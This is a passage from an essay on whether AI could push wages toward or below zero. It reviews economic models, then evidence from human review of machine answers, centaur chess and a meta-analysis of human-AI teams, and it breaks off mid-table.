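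Labour's share of income still tends to zero as compute grows. People earn half of all income when there is just enough compute to replace everyone, and 1% when there is 99 times as much, although their wages are the same. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18, and that computers might one day reach 10^54. On those figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, but if computers reached 10^54, people's share would be too small to notice.

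Supplementary work offers stability, but this limit still applies to its wages, because firms would automate the work if people doing it earned more than the cost of replacing them. Wages can still grow if technology improves. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI carries out scientific research. The formula for output in that economy implies that wages rise as the research makes each unit of compute more productive, but more slowly than total income.

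Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market would employ them outside it only if their work were worth at least as much there. The argument compares total wages, so people with particular skills can still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, people in the zone would have to compete with AGI for them, although Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both.

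This result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models start from different conditions. In Restrepo's economy before AGI, people produce everything without any compute. Korinek and Suh likewise find that the wage is the same with full automation as with none. Their simulated workers lose because they begin with plenty of machinery, which becomes more valuable in other uses after AGI. The return on a unit of machinery more than triples, so people who wanted to keep working in the old way could not afford their old tools. Workers today also depend on machinery, so Restrepo's guarantee is weaker for them than it first appears.

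The transition to this end state could be gradual or abrupt. If compute is the main limit, firms automate each kind of work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. When machines can do the last task left to a group of workers, that group's pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

### When compute has no price

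A person whose wage equals the value of the compute they save earns nothing if compute is free. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show when this would happen. In their model, people and AI agents try to solve problems of varying difficulty, and each solved problem produces one unit of output. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person or an AI for help, which takes some of the helper's time.

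Suppose the AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a request for help takes it half as long as taking on a problem itself. A person who cannot solve anything alone passes every problem to the AI. Each problem they take on yields 0.85 units of output on average. The AI could have produced 0.425 units alone in the time it spends helping, so the person adds the other 0.425, which is their wage. They add this value by handling the rest of the job, which saves the AI time.

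In this model, as long as there are more problems worth solving than people and AI can take on, everyone has work and total labour income is higher than before AI. But a person exactly as knowledgeable as the AI always loses, because AI agents are perfect substitutes for them. The most knowledgeable people always gain, and the least knowledgeable gain if the AI is good enough to be a useful adviser.

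The effect of better AI on pay can also depend on what the AI gets better at. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models an AI that surpasses people in one kind of knowledge and lags behind them in another. When the AI improves where it is already strong, people's pay rises because it asks them fewer questions they cannot answer. When it improves where people are stronger, pay falls if people and AI can combine partial solutions, because the AI relies less on what people know. If they can share only complete solutions, pay may rise instead. This partly supports the view that AI with uneven abilities protects workers, but only for certain kinds of teamwork.

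Ide and Talamàs then let compute become so plentiful that there are too few problems to occupy every AI agent. Some agents are idle, so the price of compute falls to zero. Everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, because giving them a problem adds nothing when an idle agent could have handled it at least as well. People who know more than the AI keep their jobs and work on the problems it cannot solve. IESE Business School illustrates the case with a health service that has enough computing power for AI to screen every medical issue.

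Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, uses this model to ask when people would become like horses, and gives three conditions that must all hold. The AI must be able to work without a person for each job, there must be more compute than opportunities to use it, and creating new opportunities must cost too much. To create an opportunity, someone has to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. Firms will do this only if it costs less than the AI's work is worth.

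If every job needed a person, abundant compute would make human time the only scarce input, and all income would go to workers.

In the earlier example, an AI attempt is worth 0.85 on average. If preparing an opportunity costs 0.60, firms keep creating opportunities until compute is scarce, and the price of compute is the remaining 0.25. If preparation costs 0.90, they stop creating them, and compute becomes free. Garicano correctly concludes that wages stay positive in the first case, but they may be very low. At a preparation cost of 0.60, the person who needs help with everything adds only 0.125, down from 0.425, and this shrinks towards zero as the cost approaches 0.85.

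A price of exactly zero is also an extreme case. Running an idle computer uses electricity, so a person who did the work instead could still save its owner that cost. The saving would be more than zero, though it might be too little to live on.

### Dividing capital between people and machines

Cheaper goods lower the cost of living, so it is not obvious why AI should reduce the value of work faster than the cost of upkeep. A reader raised this difficulty about horses and their feed under the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The essay's author replied with a small model in which people compete with machines for equipment. Total output is

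*Y* = *H* × *L*^α × *K*₁^(1 − α) + *M* × *K*₂.

The first part comes from people working with equipment *K*₁, and the second from fully automatic production with capital *K*₂. *H* is the technology that makes people more productive, and *M* is the technology of automatic production. The exponent α is usually about two-thirds.

Firms move capital between the two until another unit earns the same in either:

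(1 − α) × *H* × (*L*/*K*₁)^α = *M*.

Rearranging gives the equipment for each worker:

*K*₁/*L* = ((1 − α) × *H*/*M*)^(1/α).

When automatic production improves faster than human work, people get less equipment. The wage is what one more worker adds to the first part of output:

*w* = α × *H* × (*K*₁/*L*)^(1 − α).

Putting the equipment per worker into this formula and converting to yearly growth rates, written *g*, gives

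*g*(*w*) = (*g*(*H*) − (1 − α) × *g*(*M*))/α.

The wage holds steady only if *H* grows at (1 − α) times the rate of *M*. If α is two-thirds, human-augmenting technology has to improve a third as fast as full automation. In the table below, human-augmenting technology improves by 2% a year.

| Growth of automatic technology | Growth of the wage | Time for the wage to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | +2% a year | Does not halve |
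| 6% a year | 0 | Does not halve |
| 10% a year | −2% a year | 35 years |
| 30% a year | −12% a year | 6 years |

A worker who earns ten times their upkeep would earn less than their upkeep after about 115 years in the third row and 19 years in the last. The wage in this model is already measured in goods, so a general fall in prices would not raise it. Cheaper goods would help only if the things people need to live on became cheaper relative to other goods, and Barnett's competition for land could make them relatively more expensive.

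Saving more does not raise wages either. The economy's total capital does not appear in the wage formula, because any addition goes into automatic production. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, investment can restore wages as long as some tasks still need people.

Trammell analyses nearly the same model, except that human-augmenting technology multiplies the number of workers instead of the output they produce with their equipment. Measured that way, human-augmenting technology has to grow half as fast as automatic technology. Trammell told Barnett that this movement of capital away from people might justify more pessimism about wages than Barnett's argument from scarce land does.

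The model also suggests a difference between people and horses. The essay's guess is that horse-augmenting technology stood still between 1910 and 1960. If so, any improvement in automatic production would have reduced a horse's value. Technology that helps people is still improving, and governments or firms could choose to develop it faster. It is uncertain whether it could keep pace with automatic production, because AI research might speed up both kinds of technology or mainly the automatic kind.

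### How far wages can fall in each model

In all of these models, at least some workers' pay can fall while their work still adds to output. The models differ in how far it can fall.

| Model | What the wage depends on | Lowest level of value |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Land and capital per worker, counting AGI as workers | Below upkeep |
| Trammell's robots | Price of a robot compared with equipment | Below upkeep, if robots are cheap enough |
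| Korinek and Suh | Output of a machine, once labour is no longer scarce | Below upkeep, if a machine produces less than a person needs |
| Restrepo | Compute needed to replace the worker | Below upkeep, if that compute is cheap enough |
| Ide and Talamàs; Garicano | Price of compute, which can be zero | Zero, for people less able than the AI |
| Divided capital | Growth of human-augmenting and automatic technology | Below upkeep, approaching zero |

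Most of the models include no figure for upkeep, so they cannot be used to determine whether wages would fall below it. Restrepo's accountant might earn $50,000 or $500, depending on how much compute the work takes. Barnett comes closest to arguing that wages would fall that far, by comparing the energy needs of people and machines, but this argument also depends on how efficient AGI becomes.

The conclusion that human work adds nothing requires a much stronger assumption, that AI stands idle because nobody can find enough for it to do. If owners of AI can always find another use for it, however minor, a person who takes over some of its work frees it for that use and so adds some value. No model in the table gives work a negative value, because firms can leave a person out at no cost.

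## When one more worker lowers output

A worker has a negative marginal product if output is lower with the worker than without, before anyone has paid a wage. If *f*(*n*) is output when *n* people take part, as before, the last person's marginal product is

*f*(*n*) − *f*(*n* − 1),

and the claim is that this number can fall below zero. A volunteer who turns 100 units of output into 99 meets this definition.

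Whether a worker lowers output depends on who or what would do the job if that person left. A bad cook may be better than no cook, but worse than an idle machine that could do the cooking instead.

### Formulas that rule it out

The formulas economists normally use can't test this claim, because they exclude it from the start. In Barnett's formula, a worker's marginal product works out as

*a* × *Y*/*L*.

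Output *Y*, the number of workers *L* and the exponent *a* are all positive, so the result is positive too, however many workers share the same equipment. Formulas like this can produce wages very close to zero, but no choice of numbers will make an extra worker lower output.

A formula for output can allow an extra worker to lower it. If *n* cooks in a small kitchen produce 20*n* − *n*² meals, ten cooks make 100 meals and eleven make 99. Whoever writes this formula assumes the drop, just as whoever uses the standard formula assumes it away. To find out whether an extra worker really lowers output, we have to look at how it could happen and whether anyone has seen it happen.

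### Surplus workers on farms and in markets

Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, described countries with so many people relative to land and capital that labour's marginal product was "negligible, zero, or even negative" in large parts of the economy. In most of the examples, the marginal product is zero. Some family farms were so small that if several members had left for other jobs, the rest could have cultivated the land just as well. Docks and railway stations had far more porters than they needed, and often half could have left without reducing output.

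Lewis adds that the relatives who stayed on the farm would have to work harder. So the marginal product of an hour's work could still be positive, even though removing a person left output unchanged. Lewis's claim is therefore weaker than the definition above, which holds everyone else's effort fixed.

Market stalls come closest to a negative case. Lewis thought customers might be better off with fewer stalls, because shopkeepers' margins might fall. Crowding could also reduce the quantity sold. Suppose ten stalls sell 100 baskets of fruit a day, and an eleventh blocks the aisle so that the market sells only 99. If the stalls share the trade equally, each now sells nine. The newcomer lowers the total by one basket a day but has no reason to leave, because he earns a living from the nine he sells.

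An employer who owned all the stalls would have closed the eleventh. Lewis therefore assumed that profit-seeking employers stop hiring when the marginal product falls to the wage, well before it reaches zero. He made an exception for employers bound by custom. In Barbados, 16% of the population worked in domestic service, partly because people were expected to keep servants to maintain their social standing. Many businesses also kept "messengers" who mostly sat outside office doors. Even for these employees, Lewis claimed only that the marginal product might be negligible or zero.

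Economists argued for years about whether such surplus labour existed. Theodore Schultz tried to settle the question by studying the influenza epidemic of 1918–19, which killed millions of people in India. If many farm workers had been surplus, the survivors should have been able to sow as much land as before. The area sown fell, so Schultz concluded that the workers who died had been adding to output.

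Sen (1967), in *Surplus labour in India*, criticised the test because deaths in an epidemic differ from the departure of workers whom farms can spare. Influenza might kill most of one family and miss the next, leaving one farm unsown while its neighbour still has too many workers. The objection is good, but it shows only that the marginal product of labour could still have been zero. Evidence for a negative marginal product would have been a harvest that rose because there were fewer workers, and Schultz found no such rise.

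Later studies of farms gave conflicting results. In *A Theory of Surplus Labour*, Basu defines surplus labour as workers who could be removed without lowering total output, and notes that economists increasingly came to doubt the theory behind it. Lewis's own argument does not depend on surplus labour in this sense, because it requires only that more people are willing to work at a subsistence wage than there are jobs.

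### Coordination and delay

Software projects provide a better-documented mechanism. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large programming project at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, but it became famous as Brooks's law.

Newcomers have to learn the project from someone who would otherwise be working on it. They also add to the time everyone spends coordinating. If each member of a team has to coordinate with every other, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of three has 3 pairs and a team of five has 10.

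In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. The manager then adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress that month. The table shows how many of the 12 person-months are complete, before counting any extra work that adding people creates.

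| End of month | Original team of three | With two people added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | Finished |

The newcomers have a negative effect in the third month and a positive one by the end of the fourth. But the team must also divide the work again, lose some of what it has already done and test for longer. Brooks judged that the project would then finish no sooner than if nobody had joined. By the figures above, this extra work would have to total three person-months to cancel the newcomers' contribution, and more than that to delay the project. So the example shows a clear loss in the third month, but over the whole project it shows only that the newcomers might not help.

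Brooks's law does not apply to every kind of work. People picking cotton or reaping wheat hardly need to communicate, so adding workers gets the job done sooner. Where one step has to follow another, extra people may make no difference. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months and cannot be divided among several women.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, looked for the effect in a huge set of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that output per developer tends to fall as teams grow, according to a summary in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025). Other researchers found that output grew faster than the team in open-source projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though this pattern weakened above ten members, according to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024).

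Output per person can fall while total output rises. If five developers write 10 features each and six write 9 each, adding the sixth lowers the average but raises the total from 50 to 54. The total falls only if the average drops below about 8.3. The GitHub results are therefore good evidence that large teams are less efficient, but weak evidence that their last members reduce total output.

Delay could matter more when people work with machines, because the difference in speed is so large. For example, a machine that does a job in ten one-minute steps would finish 48 jobs in an eight-hour day. If a person took over one step and did it perfectly but needed 20 minutes, the day's output would fall to at most 24 jobs, even if the machine worked on other jobs while it waited.

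Handovers can have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that uses AI for several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last result. Giving a middle step to a person splits this chain, so the firm has to check the AI's work before that step as well as at the end.

For example, suppose each check takes 10 minutes, the AI succeeds at each of three steps about 93% of the time, and failed work has to be redone and rechecked. If the AI does all three steps, checking them together takes about 12 minutes on average, because all three succeed about 80% of the time. If a person does the middle step by hand in 8 minutes, the firm spends about 11 minutes checking the first step, 8 doing the second and 11 checking the third, or 30 in all. The total rises even though doing the middle step by hand takes less time than the 11 minutes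 needed to check the AI's work on that step alone.

This qualifies the earlier argument from comparative advantage, which treated each task separately. Demirer and colleagues found that firms' use of AI fits the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The effect should weaken if checking costs less, because the extra cost of using a person comes from the added checkpoint.

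### Errors that spoil a chain

A worker can also lower output by making mistakes that ruin other people's work. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed because one small component, a seal called an O-ring, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this kind of failure. Each worker's quality, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives their step on average. If a perfect product is worth *V*, the expected value after *n* steps is

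*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If a product takes ten steps, each done at a quality of 0.99, it keeps 90.4% of its full value. If the quality of one step drops to 0.90, it keeps 82.2%. For a product worth $1,000 at full value, that one worker's lower quality costs the firm $82, even though the others work as well as before. Adding workers does not make up the loss, because Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

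Whether the worker's marginal product is negative depends on who would otherwise do the step. If nobody would, the finished good is worthless, and even a careless worker adds $822. If a machine with a quality of 0.99 would do it, the worker subtracts $82 but also frees the machine for other work. If that time is worth $100 elsewhere, the worker still adds $18, as the horse did by freeing the tractor. The worker therefore lowers total output only when the machine's time is worth less than the output lost to the worker's additional mistakes.

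Kremer noticed that the formula could make someone worthless to a particular firm. A builder could offer a job to a bricklayer far less skilled than the rest of the team, but the wage "might even be negative". In the model, the bricklayer still finds work, because firms end up hiring people of similar quality. A team of ten workers at 0.90 preserves 35% of the product's value. Ignoring capital, each earns about 39% as much as a worker in a team at 0.99. The small difference in quality greatly reduces their pay, but their work still has positive value.

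The same multiplication can make people more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find that workers' income can rise when machines take over some of the steps, because the remaining steps matter more and workers have more time for them. Suppose a person does one step of ten and improves from 0.90 to 0.95. If the other nine steps are at 0.95, this adds $32 to a $1,000 product. If machines have raised the other nine to 0.99, it adds $46, and slipping back to 0.90 would lose the same $46.

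Mistakes late in the process also destroy more value, because they ruin the work of every earlier step. In Kremer's example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. By this logic, people who are less reliable than machines should do the early steps. Firms often put a person at the end instead, to check the machine's work, which can make sense because a checker can fix earlier mistakes as well as make new ones.

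### Correcting and spoiling a machine's answers

Suppose a machine answers questions and is right with probability *p*. A person then reviews every answer and has the final say. The person corrects a share *c* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers by changing them to wrong ones. Errors make up 1 − *p* of the answers, so the person's effect on the share of correct answers is

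(1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*.

This is negative once *p* is greater than

*c*/(*c* + *s*).

Suppose a careful reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and spoils only 2% of its correct answers. With *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.02, the threshold is 0.5/0.52, or 96.2%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers as the machine improves and the reviewer stays the same.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Person's effect | Final accuracy |
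|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | +32 | 93.2% |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | +6 | 95.6% |
| 96.2% | 19 | 19 | 0 | 96.2% |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | −15 | 97.5% |

The person is no worse at the job, but goes from adding 32 correct answers to removing about 15 because there are fewer errors left to correct and more correct answers to spoil. The final accuracy keeps rising down the table, so a manager who looked only at the combined result would see steady improvement. To see the harm, the manager would have to compare that result with the machine working alone.

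Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to language models that revise their own or other models' answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) contains an early version of it, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a small rate of harm can cancel a much larger rate of recovery if most answers were already right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition as a ratio. Review helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 3 when the machine is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The reviewer in the table has a ratio of 25, which is enough at 95% but far too low at 99%.

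*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives a real example with AI reviewers. A model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 786 right. Two slightly better models, which had each scored 803 when answering the questions alone, then reviewed its answers.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 98 of 214 | 93 of 214 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 122 of 786 | 66 of 786 |
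| Final number correct | 762 | 813 |
| Break-even accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *s*) | 74.7% | 83.8% |

The original accuracy of 78.6% lies between the two break-even points, so the first reviewer lowered accuracy and the second raised it. The first reviewer was better than the machine at answering questions and corrected more errors than the second reviewer, but it changed far too many correct answers to be useful as a checker.

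The formula is simple arithmetic and holds for any reviewer, human or not. Whether people worsen the results of good machines depends on their values of *c* and *s*, which only experiments can measure. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on spotting lies in which people guided by a model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate.

### What the harmful reviewer assumes

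The illustration assumes that the person's verdict is final, that *c* and *s* stay the same as the machine improves, that the person reviews every answer, and that only the number of correct answers matters. Dropping any one of these assumptions can raise the effect at 99% accuracy to zero or above.

A firm could treat the person's objection as a reason to look again instead of as a final decision. Let α be the share of good corrections that the firm accepts, and β the share of harmful changes. Bui and Mai show that the same balance then applies to the accepted changes, so the effect becomes

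α(1 − *p*)*c* − β*ps*.

If a second check lets through 90% of the good corrections and 10% of the harmful ones, the reviewer adds 4.5 correct answers per 1,000 and spoils about 2, for a gain of about 2.5. If the firm ignores every correction, the reviewer has no effect on the number of correct answers.

This protection already operates by accident in some AI systems. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that reviewed its own answers and rejected 35% of the correct ones. This did little damage because the model that revised the answers ignored 83% of these false rejections. If it had followed all of them, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

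A second person could do the filtering. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. When the AI was right, this tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. A more accurate machine needs a more selective tiebreaker, and 71% would not be enough for the illustrative machine at 99%. The tiebreaker would still let through 29% of the 20 harmful changes, or nearly 6, which is more than the 5 good corrections there are to gain.

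Reviewers could also change how they work as the machine improves. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who still catches half the errors can spoil no more than about one correct answer in 200 to break even, instead of one in 50. A reviewer who comes to trust the machine completely changes no answers and has no effect. In an example Reitich gives, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school maths problems right. Its score fell to 183 when it revised its answers unaided, but rose to 195 when the researchers let it revise only the wrong ones, so that it couldn't spoil any correct answers.

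*c* may also fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, and cites an analysis in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. If a reviewer who spoils 2% of correct answers catches only a fifth of the errors, the threshold drops from 96.2% to 90.9%. So if the rates aren't fixed, the threshold can rise or fall, depending on which rate falls faster.

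Showing the person fewer cases may help more. Suppose the machine can mark 50 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and these include 8 of its 10 errors. Within that group it is right only 84% of the time, well below the threshold. A person who reviews just those answers corrects 4 and spoils about 1, for a net gain of about 3. If no group of answers fell below the threshold, the firm could send the person none, and the effect would be zero.

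*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses this method to check factual claims, and asks people to judge only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Those may also be the cases where people find it hardest to resist a wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two leading answers to 122 such questions improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not clearly improve it when the model was wrong. If the person in the illustration corrected only a tenth of the errors in the doubtful group, the gain would disappear.

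The last assumption is that every answer counts equally. At 99% the person corrects 5 errors and spoils about 20 correct answers, so the review does as much good as harm if correcting an error matters about four times as much as spoiling a correct answer. A hospital might accept 20 unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid missing 5 tumours. If spoiling a correct answer matters more than correcting an error, the review does more harm than an equal weighting suggests.

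People may also contribute something other than correct answers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, explains that someone using a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, brings information the tool lacks and takes responsibility for the decision. It argues that this division of labour breaks down with general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis. The person may then have little information to add but can still take responsibility. If that is worth more to the people affected than 15 correct answers in 1,000, the person's total contribution remains positive.

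## What experiments show about people working with better machines

A careful reviewer can make a very accurate machine's results worse, but whether people do so depends on how well they judge when the machine is wrong. Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. An IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. A year later Kasparov tried a new kind of match, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. A person and an engine playing together became known as a centaur, which many writers saw as a model for the future of work.

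### Centaurs against engines

Eight online freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let entrants use any engine, hardware and human help, or leave an engine to play by itself. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that the results favoured centaurs (humans playing with engines), although engines playing alone drew many of their games. Centaurs had a clearer advantage in tournaments that gave them time to prepare for each opponent.

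The moves themselves are weaker evidence in the centaurs' favour. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses an engine from 2013 to assess 850 performances from these tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the 2013 engine's choice of move. But when performances were ranked by the size of their errors, freestyle players had slightly fewer than half of the best ones. The best engine results came mainly from matches with more thinking time, so the conditions were not equal.

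A 2014 chess tournament with 30 entrants and $20,000 in prizes allowed a direct comparison between centaurs (humans playing with an engine's help) and engines playing alone. Entrants chose between the two in each round. Nickel, the tournament director, counted the games between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
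| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic (a private engine) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

A draw is worth half a point, so the centaurs led by 53.5 to 42.5. They were a little lucky to have the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and about 44% with Black. At those rates, they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often.

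That is a small advantage, and chance could explain it. If each of the 37 games with a winner had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would happen about one time in ten. The games also don't isolate what the people contributed. Some centaurs ran several computers at once, while Cryptic, which scored evenly against the centaurs, ran on unusually powerful hardware. If a faster computer can make up for a missing person, the person is worth no more to the team than the price of that computer.

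One game from the tournament shows how a person could help. Erdogan Günes, playing as a centaur, had a queen check that would have won. Several engines rated it no better than a draw, because the attack required a rook sacrifice and the advantage appeared only about ten moves later. In later tests on an ordinary computer, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first and Stockfish took three. But when someone entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A player who suspected the check was good could therefore have directed the engine to analyse it. Günes trusted the engines' initial evaluation, and the game went into an equal endgame.

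Human players also put their teams at a disadvantage in some ways. According to Nickel, centaurs lost time operating their engines and made mistakes such as misreading the analysis. An engine playing alone could calculate without interruption and prepare its reply during the opponent's time. Molina, who came sixth, complained in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that other accounts praised the quality of the chess and overlooked the blunders and missed games that helped to decide the standings. The centaur team Intagrand won with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

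Three years later, an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament on the same website, and the best centaur came third. One tournament can't establish that centaurs had become worse than engines, but it suggests that their advantage had disappeared or was too small to notice.

### Which human skills still mattered

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players who played in ordinary tournaments as well as centaur or engine tournaments. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a higher rating had no measurable effect on the chance of winning, because every player had access to an engine that played far better than they did.

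In centaur chess, where people play with an engine's help, skill at working with the engine replaced ordinary chess skill. The researchers measured this skill using each player's earlier centaur results. An increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. Being good at ordinary chess did not make someone better at working with an engine. In engine tournaments, where people chose and adjusted the engine but let it make the moves, those with the equivalent skill lost less often.

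So the person still affected the result, but the study can't show whether the effect was positive, because it included no games between centaurs and unaided engines. The best centaur players may have improved the engine's play more than others did, or they may only have harmed it less.

The study also found that draws were more common in games where machines had a larger role, making up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. As engines approach perfect play, even a person who can improve on an engine's moves has fewer chances to turn that into a win.

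### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, the international federation allows players to use engines. Players have several days for each move, which removes the time pressure that hurt centaurs in faster games. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how human research could still win such games a few years ago. In one game, a respected opening book recommended castling, and the engines of the time also chose it because it kept an extra pawn, but the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards had found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 another move prepared in advance beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion.

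ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also describes opening research as joint work between player and engine, and warns against thinking that the engine does everything.

Edwards believes that newer engines based on neural networks changed this. In the world championship final that began in 2020, Edwards tried a plan too slow for an engine to foresee, which involved forcing the opponent to advance one pawn step by step. One of these steps took 37 moves. The rest of the plan would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the usual rules of chess allow a draw after 50 such moves, so Edwards abandoned the plan and the game was drawn. Edwards still became world champion, with two wins and 14 draws, but one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, before players had useful engines, with 12 more wins than losses.

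Wins have become rare in the recent finals. The figures come from a chess.com post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, and from two of the federation's own reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025, 2026).

| World championship final | Finished games | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17, of which 13 were against the same player |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10, all against a player who died |
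| 34th (2024–, as of August 2026) | About 57 of 105 | All | 0 |

Ten people shared the 33rd title because each had drawn every game except the one against Alexander Dronov, the former champion who died. The 120 games among the other 16 players were all drawn.

These results are good evidence that people no longer add anything that affects the score. They do not prove that people have no useful ideas, because both sides have human help and equal contributions could cancel out. Also, if perfect play leads to a draw, no idea can beat it. But a firm in this position would be paying for work that does not change the result, so that work would have a marginal product of zero and a negative net value.

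The same results are evidence against the idea that people do harm. If players often overruled their engines with bad moves, some of them would lose. Without the player who lost 13 games, the 32nd final had four wins in 120 games. The games averaged 42 moves by each side, so the players made about 10,000 moves, of which perhaps four lost a game. People who have plenty of time and know that the engine is stronger can follow its advice, and then their participation takes effort but does not make the results worse.

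### Whether the human became a liability

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the stronger claim that the human half of a centaur became a "net liability". Gwern estimates that centaurs were useful in chess for barely a decade and would have lost their advantage sooner if more people had worked on computer chess or the tournaments had continued. This timeline is common in writing about AI and jobs. Coey (2026), for example, dates the centaur age from 2005 to around 2014 without citing any games.

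A decade is a reasonable estimate of how long centaurs had an advantage, since they still led engines slightly in 2014 and an engine finished ahead of them in 2017. There is much less evidence that they then became worse than engines. A decline is plausible in fast games, where operating an engine takes time and a mistake can lose the game. In correspondence chess, people seem to add nothing and do almost no harm. A proper test would have the same engine play on the same hardware with and without a person, over enough games to detect a small difference.

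Gwern thinks centaurs in Go were useful for a year at most, because programs had moved so far ahead of people. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but lost one game after misjudging the position, and Gwern accepts that a top player might have caught such a mistake. By 2017 a stronger version had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and DeepMind soon produced an even stronger one.

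A person who often overruled one of these programs would probably play worse than the program alone. But this conclusion is based on the separate strengths of the person and the program, not on games between human-program teams and programs alone. A weak player who always accepts the program's move does not make its play worse, however much stronger the program is.

Gwern's criticism was aimed at optimists such as Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used centaurs to reassure people about their jobs. One reader replied that chess and Go, in which the players have few options and can see everything, tell us little about other work. Gwern answered that the optimists had been happy to generalise from chess while it suited them. That is a fair reply to them, but it doesn't make chess a better guide to medicine or law. (Cowen had in any case doubted by 2013 that centaurs would stay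 ahead for much longer.)

### A hundred experiments outside games

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on other kinds of work. The researchers searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured how well people and AI each did a task alone and how well they did it together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results.

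To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
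| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

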